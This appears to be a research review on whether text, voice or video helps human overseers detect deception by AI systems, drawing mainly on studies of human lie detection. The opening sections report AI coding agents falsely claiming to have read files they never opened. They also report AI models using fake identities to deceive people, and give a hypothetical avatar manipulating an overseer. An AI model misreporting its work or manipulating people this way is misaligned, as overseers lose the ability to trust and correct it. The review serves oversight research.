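# Does restricting people to text help or hurt them in detecting deception by AI systems?

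## The question and how detection is measured

Deception detection is the task of judging whether someone is telling the truth. Psychologists have studied it since at least the 1940s, nearly always with human liars, and have asked whether a judge does better with a transcript, a voice, a face or all of these together. People who supervise AI systems now face the same question. An AI system can answer in plain text, or it can converse live through a synthetic voice or an animated face, and whoever builds the tools for supervising it has to choose between them.

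Suppose a company asks an AI agent to review forty files of code for security flaws. The agent opens twenty-five, then reports that it has read all forty and found nothing serious. One overseer (a person who judges an AI system's outputs in order to train, approve, correct or stop it) reads this report in a chat window. Another hears the same words from an avatar, an animated face with a steady, friendly voice, and can interrupt it with questions. One of the two overseers may be better placed to notice that the report is false.

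False accounts of this kind are common. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 leading coding agents code or documents to review and compared each final report with the record of what the agent had done. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened. In about four out of five of those runs, it did not tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. When agents made this false claim, they missed planted defects almost twice as often as when they opened every file. The researchers found the omissions and false claims by checking the record, which a busy overseer may not do.

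Mistakes by overseers matter because developers use human judgements to train models. Human raters say which of a model's outputs they prefer, and training shifts the model towards outputs of that kind. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists reasons to expect systematic error in these ratings, including limited attention, cognitive biases and flawed reasoning. If a rater believes the report about the forty files and rewards it, training makes similar reports more likely. The problem grows as tasks get harder. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, and there are others they can't demonstrate but can judge from the result. For some tasks, as Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) pointed out in *AI safety via debate*, the flaw in an answer may be too subtle for a person to find without help.

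People also judge AI systems' actions after training. AISI expects automated filters to flag suspicious actions and a person to confirm any costly response. That person may be reading unfamiliar code and reviewing many cases, nearly all of which are fine.

### Four different judgements

"Is the AI deceiving me?" combines several questions that require different evidence. The simplest is whether a statement is false. In the example, the overseer can answer this by comparing the report with the list of files the agent opened, without considering the agent's motives.

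It is harder to tell whether the speaker is misleading the overseer on purpose. Deception, unlike an honest mistake, means causing a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. Some philosophers and engineers hesitate to apply the word to software because it seems to require an intention. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of examples and risks, avoids this problem by defining deception as systematically causing false beliefs "as a way of promoting an outcome different than seeking the truth". *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey, also sets intentions aside and counts a system as deceptive if its signals produce false beliefs and actions that benefit the system. Under either definition, one false report is weak evidence of deception, because an agent that miscounted its files would write the same sentence. Repeated errors that make the work look complete are stronger evidence.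 Some cases leave less doubt. According to a UK agency's statement in ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026), AI models adopted false identities on their own and deceived people.

An overseer may also need to judge whether they are being manipulated. Manipulation means changing what someone believes or does by exploiting weaknesses in their judgement, with or without false statements. For example, the avatar could, without saying anything false, report that it had read twenty-five files, mention the approaching deadline, thank the overseer for always being so reasonable, and put on a hurt expression when they hesitated.

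A separate question is whether a person spoke the words in a recording or AI generated them. An avatar is obviously AI-generated, and knowing this gives the overseer no information about the forty files. *Detecting Deception, Not Deepfakes*, a position paper on forged media, makes this distinction for detection software, separating "was this generated by a machine?" from "is this being used to deceive someone?" The answers can differ, as when a person lies in a genuine recording or a synthetic voice reads out an accurate weather forecast.

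A single channel can help with one of these judgements and hurt another. Suppose an overseer gets a phone call, apparently from their manager, asking them to give an AI agent access to the payment system. A transcript would hide any oddity in the voice. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites an experiment by Groh and colleagues in which people were worse at telling fabricated material from real with text alone than with sound or video. The fabricated speech came from a voice actor or from speech synthesis. But a familiar voice with an urgent tone also puts pressure on the overseer to agree, and the urgency has no bearing on whether the request is sensible. Hearing the call might therefore make them better at spotting a forgery but worse at resisting a bad request.

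### What a channel carries

A channel is the form in which a message reaches the person judging it: text, sound, silent video, or video with sound. A richer channel adds voice, face, body or live interaction to the words. With text, the judge has only content cues. These are features of what the speaker says, such as detail, consistency and plausibility, that may separate truths from lies. Richer channels add demeanour, which is how a speaker looks and sounds apart from the content. Demeanour may include tells, which are involuntary signs of lying.

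Live interaction is a separate variable, because it can accompany any of these forms. An overseer can question an AI through typed chat, or watch a recorded video without being able to ask anything. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), the large review on which much of the later argument rests, coded medium and interaction separately. It covers experiments in which 24,483 people judged human liars and truth-tellers. About two-thirds of its 384 groups of judges had both sound and picture. In only 33 groups was the judge also the person the speaker was talking to, so there is much more evidence about watching liars than about questioning them.

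### Hits, false alarms and d′

In a lie-detection experiment, a judge usually receives a mixture of true and deceptive statements and decides whether each one is a lie. The hit rate is the share of lies that the judge calls lies. The false-alarm rate is the share of truths that the judge calls lies. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. It depends on the base rate, which is the share of statements that are deceptive.

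Judges also tend to call more statements true than the evidence warrants. This truth bias lowers both hits and false alarms. In Bond and DePaulo's review, which covered only human speakers, people correctly judged about 61% of truths but only about 47% of lies. A judge with a strong truth bias can score well on truths and poorly on lies without any change in the ability to tell them apart.

Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions under uncertainty, separates the ability from the leaning. As *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* sets it out, the thing to detect and the background noise each produce a spread of impressions in the judge, and the two spreads overlap. For lie detection the impression is how dishonest a statement seems. Lies may seem slightly more dishonest on average, though plenty of truths seem worse than plenty of lies. The judge sets a threshold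 and calls "lie" whenever the impression exceeds it. Lowering the threshold catches more lies and condemns more truths. The distance between the centres of the two spreads stays where it was, and that distance, measured in standard deviations, is discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A judge who cannot tell lies from truths at all has a d′ of 0, however trusting or suspicious they are.

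In an invented example, Judge A accepts 80% of truths and catches 30% of lies, while Judge B gets 55% of each right. A's score is z(0.30) − z(0.20) = −0.52 + 0.84 = 0.32, and B's is z(0.55) − z(0.45) = 0.126 + 0.126 = 0.25. The lower rows of the table assume that each judge sees 1,000 statements, 100 of them lies, and that these percentages stay the same when lies become rarer.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
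|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 30% | 55% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 45% |
| Accuracy when half the statements are lies | 55% | 55% |
| d′ | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Lies accepted, out of 100 | 70 | 45 |
| Truths rejected, out of 900 | 180 | 405 |
| Accuracy when a tenth are lies | 75% | 55% |

In the balanced test the two judges have the same score. When lies are rare, A looks far better but misses 70 of them. Someone who accepted every statement would score 90% and catch no lies. If each lie conceals a dangerous action, B is the safer overseer, provided someone can investigate the 405 honest statements that B flags. But B catches more lies only because B is more suspicious. If A lowered their threshold until their false-alarm rate matched B's 45%, A would catch about 58% of lies, slightly more than B does.

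This matters less in the laboratory literature than it might seem. Bond and DePaulo found that percentage correct and d′ ranked studies almost identically, with a correlation of .988, and 343 of their 384 groups judged equal numbers of lies and truths. The average d′ was .24, which allows at most 54.79% correct in a balanced test. Overseers of AI systems rarely work with a balanced set, so laboratory accuracy figures do not carry over to their work. Hit and false-alarm rates are more useful to them, although these may also shift after a judge has seen several hundred honest reports in a row.

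### Where the question came from

The worry about communication channels entered AI safety through debate, a method Irving and colleagues proposed for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems see a question, give opposing answers, and take turns making short statements to defend them. A human judge then picks the system that gave the most true and useful information, and only one system can win. In the proposal's example, one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not have produced these points alone but can follow each one.

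The scheme depends on a claim about both people and machines, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues doubted whether human judges were good enough for it to hold, since people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. They also conceded that training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. A capable system might talk a person into something harmful through text alone. One of their remedies was to restrict the medium by keeping each statement so short that manipulation would take many of them, which gives the opposing debater time to point it out.

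In 2018 language models could not hold a serious debate. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, therefore proposed experiments with two human debaters and a human judge, to learn how well people judge debates before AI systems could debate. But human liars may give themselves away through tone of voice, eye contact or the extra time they need to construct a plausible lie. If honest debaters won because of these tells, the result would not apply to an AI. Irving and Askell made the absence of tells one of their criteria for a good experiment, and suggested showing judges a finished transcript instead of the live exchange. They expected this to reduce the tells but not remove all of them.

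Irving and Askell's own trials showed that the remedy could be awkward. In one game, two debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog, and a judge who cannot see it has to work out which debater is honest. The judge can spoil the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because the honest player simply describes the picture while the human liar has to invent details quickly. This trick doesn't depend on voice or face, so it would also work over typed chat. In another trial, an expert debate on theoretical computer science, the organisers kept the judge's involvement to a minimum to limit tells. The lay judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar, and the honest debater never learned what had gone wrong. For the next debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout, then gave the transcript to several other people to check that the first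 judge had not been relying on facial expressions. Everyone identified the honest debater. They offered this one informal debate as an illustration rather than data, but it showed that the live questions that clear up a judge's confusion also expose the judge to tells again.

Irving and Askell used text to make an experiment fair, by removing help that a judge of AI systems would not have. That is a different reason from thinking that people judge better with text. They came closer to that idea in a list of open questions, where they asked whether restricting debate in some way would make it easier to judge. They were thinking of style, and suggested that people might judge better when statements are calm and factual than when they are emotional, or the reverse. Restricting the channel is a natural extension of this idea. The matter is still unsettled. In its agenda, AISI notes that people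 can judge human experts partly by surface features such as tone and confidence, and asks whether AI models give off any similar signals.

### What would count as help

A channel helps most directly by raising d′, so that overseers catch more lies at the same rate of false alarms. Reducing truth bias alone is less useful, because telling overseers to be more suspicious might achieve the same thing without changing the channel. It still helps when overseers accept nearly everything and missing a lie is far worse than making an unnecessary check.

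Overseers' confidence matters separately from their accuracy. An overseer who knows that a verdict is uncertain can ask for the file log or pass the case to a colleague. AISI also asks whether training would improve if developers gave more weight to the ratings that raters feel sure about. This works only when confident raters are right more often than unsure ones. A friendly voice that made everyone feel more certain without changing their accuracy would do harm, which neither d′ nor the hit rate would measure.

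These measures also would not capture manipulation that uses only true statements. To measure that, an experimenter has to look at what people do, such as how often they approve a spoken request from the avatar that they would have refused if they had read the same words. A channel could raise d′ and still lead people to approve such requests.

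## How well people detect human lies through each channel

The best measurements of how a channel affects d′ come from experiments in which people judge other people, and all the experiments below are of this kind. A researcher might film students each telling one true story and one invented story, then show the film to some judges, play only the soundtrack to others, and give the rest a transcript. If the readers distinguish lies from truths as well as the viewers do, the voice and face added nothing that the viewers could use.

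### Accuracy over all channels

Bond and DePaulo took their data from 206 documents, dated from 1941 to 2005, which cover judgements of 6,651 statements. In the typical experiment, 41 judges each assessed 16 strangers, who spoke for about 52 seconds apiece. Most judges were college students. Bond and DePaulo left out any experiment that gave judges a polygraph, training or another systematic aid, so their figures describe unaided judgements made on the spot.

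The judges' mean d′ of 0.24 amounts to about 54% correct verdicts, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the 292 groups of judges who gave lie-or-truth verdicts, the middle half scored between 50% and 58%. One group scored 73% and another 31%, but results varied widely only among experiments with few judgements, where chance has more effect. After allowing for chance differences between samples of judges, Bond and DePaulo estimated that true accuracy varied between studies with a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points. Selective publication probably did not distort the average, because accuracy was almost the same in unpublished experiments (53.8%) as in published ones (53.2%).

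Experiments differed more in how suspicious the judges were than in how well they told lies from truths. Where judges caught more lies, they also tended to mistake more truths for lies (the correlation between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths was −.53). An accusation from these judges was weak evidence of lying, because when half the statements were lies, judges were right 56% of the time when they said "lie" and 54% of the time when they said "truth".

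In 20 comparisons, police officers, psychiatrists, auditors and other people whose work exposes them to lies did no better than ordinary judges of the same statements. Judges who had already seen or heard the speaker did slightly better than those who had not, averaging 55.9% accuracy against 52.3%.

### Comparing one channel with another

Since judges start only four points above chance, losing a channel cannot lower their accuracy much, though gaining one might raise it. To isolate the effect, Bond and DePaulo used 50 studies that deliberately varied the channel, which gave 177 comparisons between accuracy in two channels. They expressed each difference as d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. This is not the d′ of signal detection theory. A negative d in the table means that judges did worse with the channel named first, so a d of −.40 means that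 their average accuracy with that channel was 0.4 standard deviations lower than with the other.

| Channels compared | Number of comparisons | Difference in accuracy (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Silent video and sound with video | 58 | −.44 |
| Silent video and sound alone | 34 | −.37 |
| Silent video and transcript | 10 | −.28 |
| Sound alone and sound with video | 47 | −.06 |

Judges who watched video without sound were worse at detecting lies than judges who watched with sound, only listened, or only read transcripts. The other three groups did not differ significantly from one another. When the sound was off, seeing more or less of the speaker made little difference. Bond and DePaulo also measured how much more honest truths looked than lies, with zero meaning that judges could not tell them apart. The score was .01 for judges who saw only the face, −.15 for those who saw only the body, and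 .12 for those who saw both.

The wider literature, which includes experiments with only one channel, also puts silent video last. Judges got 50.5% right with silent video, 53.0% with sound alone and 54.0% with both. These averages come from different experiments with different liars, so the picture may not be the reason for the one-point gap between sound alone and sound with video. When Bond and DePaulo adjusted for other features of the studies, such as whether speakers had time to prepare, that gap shrank to about a quarter of a point, while silent video remained more than three points behind.

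A d of .44 is a medium-sized effect by the standards of social psychology, but here it corresponds to a gap of roughly 3.5 percentage points because most judges' scores are close together.

The comparison between sound alone and sound with video is the most useful one for deciding whether to add a face to a voice. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −.11 to almost zero. Taken at face value, this means that adding video improves accuracy by about a tenth of a standard deviation at most, and perhaps not at all.

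### Gaps in the pooled evidence

There is much less evidence on text. Ten comparisons tested transcripts against silent video. Subtracting the other pairings in the table leaves at most 28 of the 177 comparisons that could have tested transcripts against sound, with or without video. With so few comparisons, a modest difference in either direction could have been missed, so a non-significant difference does not establish that reading is as good as listening.

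Bond and DePaulo analysed these comparisons with a fixed-effect method, which assumes that every experiment estimates the same true difference and that the results otherwise vary only by chance. But the value of seeing a face may depend on who is lying and what the lie is about. If it does, the method's confidence intervals are too narrow, and the limit of a tenth of a standard deviation for the picture may be too low.

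The lies were mostly minor, and the judges had never met the liars. In 56% of the groups, the speakers had no particular incentive to succeed. Critics have long argued that people detect serious lies more easily, and some evidence supports them. Evanoff, Porter and Black (2014), in *Video killed the radio star?*, cite an experiment in which police officers judged about 65% of truths and lies correctly in videotaped interviews with suspects. They also cite a 2009 meta-analysis by O'Sullivan and colleagues, in which 31 groups of police officers detected high-stakes lies 67% of the time. In another study of police judging high-stakes speakers, however, accuracy was at chance. Bond and DePaulo discounted occasional scores of around 70%, noting that such results come from tests with few statements or from a subset of the judges. They thought random variation was the most likely explanation.

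Nearly all the experiments also used equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (*Communication Research*, 2025) reanalyzes Bond and DePaulo's data using truth-default theory, which holds that people presume honesty unless something prompts them to doubt it. It focuses on truth bias, this 50–50 base rate, and the veracity effect, which is the tendency to judge truths more accurately than lies. Levine, who proposed the theory, treats the veracity effect as a consequence of truth bias.

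Accusations are much less reliable when lies are less common. If judges accept 61% of truths and catch 47% of lies regardless of how common lies are, and one statement in ten is a lie, only 12% of their accusations are correct, because they wrongly accuse 39% of the honest speakers, who are far more numerous. Bond and DePaulo doubted that these rates would stay fixed outside the laboratory, since both liars and judges have ideas about how common lying is in a given setting. Even so, no channel in their review gives accuracy high enough to make unaided accusations reliable when lies are rare.

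### Hiding the face

Some American, British and Canadian courts have barred women from giving evidence in a niqab, a veil that leaves only the eyes visible. Part of their reasoning was that people need to see a witness's face to tell whether she is lying. *Less is more?* (Leach, Ammar and colleagues, 2016) tested this belief in two experiments, in which witnesses wore a niqab, a hijab (which covers the hair but not the face) or no veil.

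Observers were more accurate with the veiled women. Parasearcher (2016), a blog, reports that the 232 students in the first experiment were right about 55% of the time with women in niqabs, 58% with women in hijabs and 52% with unveiled women. It gives figures of 57%, 59% and 51% for the 291 students in the second experiment. Leach and colleagues, quoted by PsyBlog, say that observers did no better than guessing with the unveiled witnesses.

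These results contradict the courts' assumption, but they do not show that hiding a face improves lie detection. If it did, accuracy should have been highest with the niqab, but it was slightly higher with the hijab in both experiments, even though the hijab leaves the whole face visible. Something else about the veiled witnesses, or about how observers approached them, probably contributed to the results.

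A separate experiment, *Detecting lies in veiled witnesses*, found no advantage for either veil. The researchers randomly assigned 60 women to wear a niqab, a hijab or no veil, then filmed them lying or telling the truth about having witnessed a transgression. The 90 laypeople who watched the films were more likely to base their verdicts on a woman's words when she wore a niqab, but veiling had no significant effect on their accuracy or on their tendency to favour one verdict. Covering the face did not make observers less accurate in any of the three experiments. Observers could still hear the voice and see some of the body in all three, so these experiments don't show how well people detect lies from text alone.

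Burgoon, Blair and Strom (2008) had people watch, listen to or read interviews with suspects in a mock theft. Those who only listened were the most accurate. Those who watched the interviews on video believed the deceivers more than the truth-tellers. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, summarise the study as finding that people with visual information accused more honest speakers and missed more lies.

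This advantage for sound alone appears in some experiments but disappears when many are pooled. *Heuristics and modalities in determining truth versus deception*, an earlier conference paper by the same three researchers (Burgoon, Blair and Strom, 2005), made the same prediction but did not confirm it. *Detecting Deception in the Military Infosphere* (Burgoon, Nunamaker and colleagues, 2007), the final report of Burgoon's five-year project for the US Air Force, concluded that the project's experiments on judges' biases favoured sound over video. Bogaard and colleagues also cite a later experiment by Culhane and colleagues in which people did better with sound alone, particularly when the speakers had committed real transgressions. But Bond and DePaulo's 47 comparisons average out very slightly in favour of including the picture.

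### Reading instead of watching

Two experiments more closely resemble the choice between a chat window and an avatar, because they compare transcripts directly with sound and video. Evanoff and colleagues studied high-stakes lies using 20 televised appeals for the return of a missing relative or for news of one. Ten of the speakers were sincere. Overwhelming evidence indicated that the other ten had murdered the relative. Each of 231 students judged all 20 appeals in one format: transcript, sound alone, silent video, or video with sound.

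Evanoff and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between their four groups, though they had expected readers and listeners to do best and readers did have the highest average. Overall accuracy was only 52.5%, which also counts against the idea that serious lies are easy to spot. Unlike in Bond and DePaulo's review, silent video was no worse than the other formats. This may be because the appeals lasted only 17 seconds on average, so even the readers had few words to work with.

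Bogaard and colleagues used longer and more ordinary statements. Fourteen people each described one real and one made-up bad experience, such as an accident or a crime. A statement lasted a little over a minute and a half. The researchers randomly assigned 246 participants to sound alone, a transcript, or sound with video, and each participant judged four truths and four lies. Before collecting data, the researchers registered a prediction that people with sound and video would do worst.

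They did come last, but chance easily explains the margin. The test for a channel effect gave F(2, 243) = 0.45, p = .64. F compares the variation between the groups with the variation that individual differences alone would produce, so a value below 1 gives no sign of a channel effect. The table compares these results with Bond and DePaulo's averages for the wider literature. Its last column shows the average of accuracy on truths and on lies.

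| Channel | Bond and DePaulo | Evanoff and colleagues | Bogaard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | no average given | 54.1% | 49.1% |
| Sound alone | 53.0% | 52.8% | 50.0% |
| Silent video | 50.5% | 52.0% | not tested |
| Sound with video | 54.0% | 51.2% | 47.4% |

The experiment by Bogaard and colleagues is weaker evidence that the channels are equal than its F value suggests. None of the three groups beat chance, and participants rated lies as slightly more credible than truths, at 6.05 against 5.95 on a ten-point scale. Because no group showed any ability to detect lies, the experiment could not show a change of channel reducing that ability. Participants had also read definitions of 17 verbal cues, such as contradictions and amount of detail, before making any judgments. Bogaard and colleagues acknowledge that this may have drawn attention to the cues. If so, people watching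 the videos may have concentrated on the words more than usual, which would narrow any gap between watching and reading.

People given only the words may also not know how to use them. Participants were asked which of the 17 cues liars show more or less often, and their answers matched earlier research for only 5.5 cues on average. Those who knew more were not significantly better at judging truths or lies.

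Earlier experiments with transcripts have produced conflicting results. Bogaard and colleagues cite one by Bradford and colleagues, in which people judging confessions did worst with sound and video. They also cite their own earlier comparison of video with transcripts, which found no significant difference. Evanoff and colleagues report that observers in a study by Davis, Markus and Walters (2006) did best with sound alone and worst with transcripts. Porter and colleagues found that channel had no effect when people judged accounts of emotional memories. If text had a large advantage or disadvantage, these results would probably agree more often.

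### Readiness to believe

The channel can also change which mistakes people make without changing how many they make. In Bond and DePaulo's review, judges were less inclined to believe a transcript than a video with sound (d = −.32). Burgoon, Blair and Strom (2005) similarly reported that truth bias was strongest for video, weaker for sound and weakest for text.

However, Bond and DePaulo had only five comparisons, and Evanoff and colleagues found the reverse. Their readers judged 59% of the appeals honest, compared with about half in the other three groups. As a result, the readers recognised 63% of the sincere speakers but only 45% of the murderers, while people with sound and video recognised 52% and 51%. Applying the d′ formula to these averages gives about 0.21 for the readers and 0.06 for the viewers. Both are close to zero, and the clearer difference is that the readers were more trusting.

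Evanoff and colleagues also asked the students how each appeal made them feel. Readers reported more sadness after the honest appeals than after the deceptive ones. Evanoff and colleagues took such reactions as a sign that people can register a lie without consciously identifying it. If so, readers' feelings about a text might hold information that their lie-or-truth verdicts leave out. But the overall averages for the seven emotions did not differ between honest and deceptive appeals, so the evidence that people detect lies unconsciously is slight.

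Bogaard and colleagues found that people called about 60% of statements truthful in every channel. Results therefore conflict even on whether text makes people more or less suspicious, so designers have little basis for choosing it to increase overseers' suspicion. Silent video has a more consistent effect, since judges believe it less often than recordings with sound, but this suspicion does not make them more accurate.

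### Lies that people type

A transcript records what someone said aloud, but a person who types a lie can revise it before anyone else sees it. Woodworth, Hancock and Goorha (2005) tested typed lies in *The Motivational Enhancement Effect* by changing the channel for the liar as well as the judge.

The researchers paired 148 students who did not know each other. Half the pairs talked face to face, and half used a text chat in which each person could edit a message before sending it. Each pair discussed four topics, such as a recent mistake or an unpleasant job. The researchers secretly told one member of each pair to be untruthful on two of the topics and gave that person about five minutes to plan. To raise the stakes, they told some of the liars that skill at lying predicts success in work and friendship. Afterwards the other member reviewed the conversation, on videotape or in a transcript,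 and rated the partner's truthfulness on each topic from 0 to 10. The liars rated their own truthfulness on the same scale.

Woodworth and colleagues measured accuracy as the distance between the two ratings, so a smaller number means better accuracy. The average distance was 3.62 in chat and 3.93 face to face, which is not a significant difference. Partners in both settings were trusting, and on average they rated lies 6.9 out of 10 for truthfulness and truths 7.7.

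The channel did matter once the researchers accounted for the liars' motivation. In chat, people gave unmotivated liars lower ratings when they lied than when they told the truth, but gave motivated liars almost the same rating either way. Face to face, people noticed a difference only in the motivated liars. The motivated liars in chat were the most successful in the experiment. Woodworth and colleagues called this a motivational enhancement effect and returned to medium and motivation in a journal article, *See No Evil* (2010).

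Each combination of channel and motivation had only 17 or 18 pairs, so the finding needs a larger replication before anyone builds on it. The incentive was also mild. Motivated liars rated the importance of deceiving their partner at 5.2 on a seven-point scale, and the other liars rated it at 4.2.

Chat hides a liar's voice and face and also allows time for editing, and the experiment cannot separate these two advantages. Woodworth and colleagues suggested separating them by typing up lies that people had told face to face and showing the transcripts to readers. An older experiment by DePaulo and colleagues, which they describe, did something similar. Motivated liars deceived judges more often than unmotivated liars did when the judges had only a verbatim transcript, and less often when the judges could also see and hear them. Those liars could not edit what they said, so editing probably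 does not explain all of chat's advantage. Restricting judges to text may remove cues that would help them detect a strongly motivated human liar, even though the average over all liars shows no loss.

### How large a difference could remain

The experiments with transcripts are precise enough to rule out a large loss of accuracy from reading, but not a small one. In the study of televised appeals, each channel had about 58 judges, whose scores had a standard deviation of about 10 points. The 2.9-point lead of readers over viewers with sound has a margin of error of roughly 3.5 points, so the true difference for those 20 appeals could range from a one-point disadvantage for reading to a six-point advantage. In the study by Bogaard and colleagues, a similar calculation gives a range from about a four-point disadvantage for reading to a seven-point advantage. Both ranges would be wider if they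 allowed for the small number of speakers, because another set of liars might be easier or harder to detect from a transcript.

Accuracy at detecting human lies falls most clearly when judges lose the words, from about 54% to 50.5%, which is barely better than guessing. Removing the picture but keeping the voice lowers accuracy by about one percentage point at most in the pooled figures. Removing the voice as well has not consistently lowered accuracy, though there are few comparisons and motivated liars may be an exception. An undetected loss of two or three points would take away most of judges' ability to detect lies, because they beat chance by only four points even with sound and video.

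## Why the channel matters when the liar is human

A channel can help a judge detect lies only if lying changes something that the channel carries. Suppose an employee falsely tells her manager that she spent Tuesday at a client's office. Lying may make her anxious, or force her to concentrate on keeping the story straight. As a result, her voice may rise or her account may stay vague. A phone call carries both signs, while an email carries only the vagueness. The manager still has to notice the signs that get through and give them the right weight.

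In *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, Levine (2018) calls explanations of this kind cue theories. These theories differ in which mental state they treat as important, and therefore in which signs they tell people to look for. Researchers developed them by studying human liars, and every speaker in the research below is human.

### Where signs of lying might come from

One possible source is emotion that escapes control, which Ekman and Friesen called leakage in 1969. In Bond and DePaulo's summary, a person telling a serious lie has to hide both the feelings that the lie conceals and any guilt, anxiety or shame about lying. Ekman and Friesen expected these feelings to show most in the legs and feet, less in the hands and least in the face. We learn to control our faces because other people react to them all the time, but we pay little attention to our feet. If this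 is right, judges should detect lies better from the body than from a close-up of the face. Judges who saw only a body did no better than those who saw only a face, but Bond and DePaulo considered the prediction still untested because there were only nine groups of body-only judges.

Lying may also take more mental effort than telling the truth, which could produce pauses, slips or a less coherent story. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) describes an experiment in which Vrij and colleagues tried to increase this effort by asking people to tell their stories in reverse order. The signs of lying became more pronounced, and judges were more accurate than when people told their stories from beginning to end.

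Liars try to control the impression they make, too. Buller and Burgoon proposed that people lying face to face hold back behaviour that might expose them and adjust when the listener seems suspicious. This effort might make them look stiff or rehearsed. But honest people also manage their behaviour so that others will believe them. DePaulo therefore expected only subtle differences, such as liars sounding less committed to what they say.

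Finally, inventing detail is hard. An honest speaker can remember the sights, sounds and places involved, but a liar has to make them up, and someone else may be able to disprove each invented detail. Liars may therefore say less or keep to generalities.

These sources of cues appear in different channels. Leaked emotion should show in the face, body and voice, so a transcript would lose most of it. Mental effort affects the voice and the words. Judges can notice missing detail in a transcript but not with the sound off, which fits the finding that they do worst with silent video.

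### How weak the signs are

DePaulo and colleagues (2003) pooled 120 studies of 158 possible cues and found that most had little or no relation to lying. For 88 of these cues, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, found a median difference between liars and truth-tellers of d = 0.10, which means the two groups' scores overlap by 96%.

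The table shows some of the most-studied cues, using Levine's summary of the same data. A positive d means liars show more of the cue. The accuracy column converts each d into the share of statements a judge could classify correctly from that cue alone, if half the statements were lies and the judge measured the cue perfectly.

| Cue | Studies | d | Accuracy from this cue alone | Where a judge could find it |
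|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 24 | −0.30 | 56% | Words |
| Sounding uncertain | 10 | 0.30 | 56% | Words and voice |
| Seeming nervous | 16 | 0.27 | 55% | Voice, face and body |
| Tense voice | 10 | 0.26 | 55% | Voice |
| High pitch | 21 | 0.21 | 54% | Voice |
| Fidgeting | 14 | 0.16 | 53% | Body |
| Pleasant face | 13 | −0.12 | 52% | Face |
| Eye contact | 32 | 0.01 | 50% | Face |
| Smiling | 27 | 0.00 | 50% | Face |

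The strongest cues to deception are in the words and the voice. Showing the speaker's face also gives a judge visual cues, but almost none of them distinguish liars from honest people.

Even these small figures may be too high. Levine points out that the effects have shrunk as evidence has accumulated. A 1981 review put the difference in vocal pitch at 2.26 standard deviations, which would make pitch an excellent cue to lying. By 2003 the estimate had fallen to 0.21. Luke (2019) used simulations to show how small samples and selective publication of positive results can exaggerate such effects. Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024) write in *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic* that detail was the only cue unaffected by this problem and, as far as they know, the only one that independent researchers have confirmed in preregistered replications.

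### The lens model

Poor accuracy could come from the speaker, who gives few signs, or from the judge, who misreads them. Brunswik's lens model, which he developed in the 1950s for judgements based on uncertain signs, separates the two. A doctor estimating whether a patient has cancer faces the same kind of problem. Hartwig and Bond applied the model to lie detection with this equation:

r_acc = R_Dec × R_Per × G

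Each term is a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

- r_acc is accuracy, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and whether the speakers were lying.
- R_Dec measures how well the best statistical combination of the available cues predicts lying. It is low when liars and honest people behave alike.
- R_Per measures how well a combination of the same cues predicts the judge's verdicts. It is low when the judge is inconsistent or responds to something else.
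- G is the correlation between those two sets of predictions. It is 1 when the judge gives the cues the same relative weights as the best combination does, and it falls when the judge relies on the wrong ones.

The equation holds if the errors in predicting lying are unrelated to the errors in predicting the judge's verdicts.

In an invented example, lack of detail correlates .40 with lying and raised pitch correlates .30. Looking away is unrelated to lying, and the three cues are uncorrelated with one another. A transcript shows the manager only how detailed the account is, while a video shows her all three cues. She judges equally consistently from either one, so R_Per is .60 for both.

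| What the manager relies on | R_Dec | R_Per | G | r_acc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript: detail | .40 | .60 | 1.00 | .24 |
| Video: detail and looking away, equally | .50 | .60 | .57 | .17 |
| Video: all three cues, equally | .50 | .60 | .81 | .24 |
| Video: detail and pitch, weighted by their value | .50 | .60 | 1.00 | .30 |

The video contains more information about lying than the transcript, but it helps the manager only if she ignores her employee's eyes, which are a useless cue. If she relies equally on all three cues, the benefit of hearing the employee's vocal pitch and the harm of watching the employee's eyes cancel out. People can therefore be equally accurate in two channels even when switching from one to the other helps them in one way and hurts them in another.

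### Wrong cues or too few cues

G should be low if judges mainly rely on the wrong cues, and R_Dec should be low if valid cues are scarce. Surveys of people's beliefs about lying suggest that they rely on the wrong cues. In 51 of 58 countries, the sign of lying that people mentioned most often involved gaze, which has almost no relation to lying.

People may not know which cues they actually rely on, however. Hartwig and Bond examined how 66 cues correlated with judges' verdicts across 153 samples of speakers. Judges tended to disbelieve people who seemed incompetent (a correlation of .59) or ambivalent (.49). Eye contact had a correlation of only −.15 with disbelief, weaker than the typical cue. They then compared each cue's relation to verdicts with its relation to actual lying. The two matched fairly well, with a correlation of .59 across 57 cues and .72 in studies that had measured both.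 Judges behaved as if the cues were much more strongly related to lying than they are, but rarely got a cue's direction wrong.

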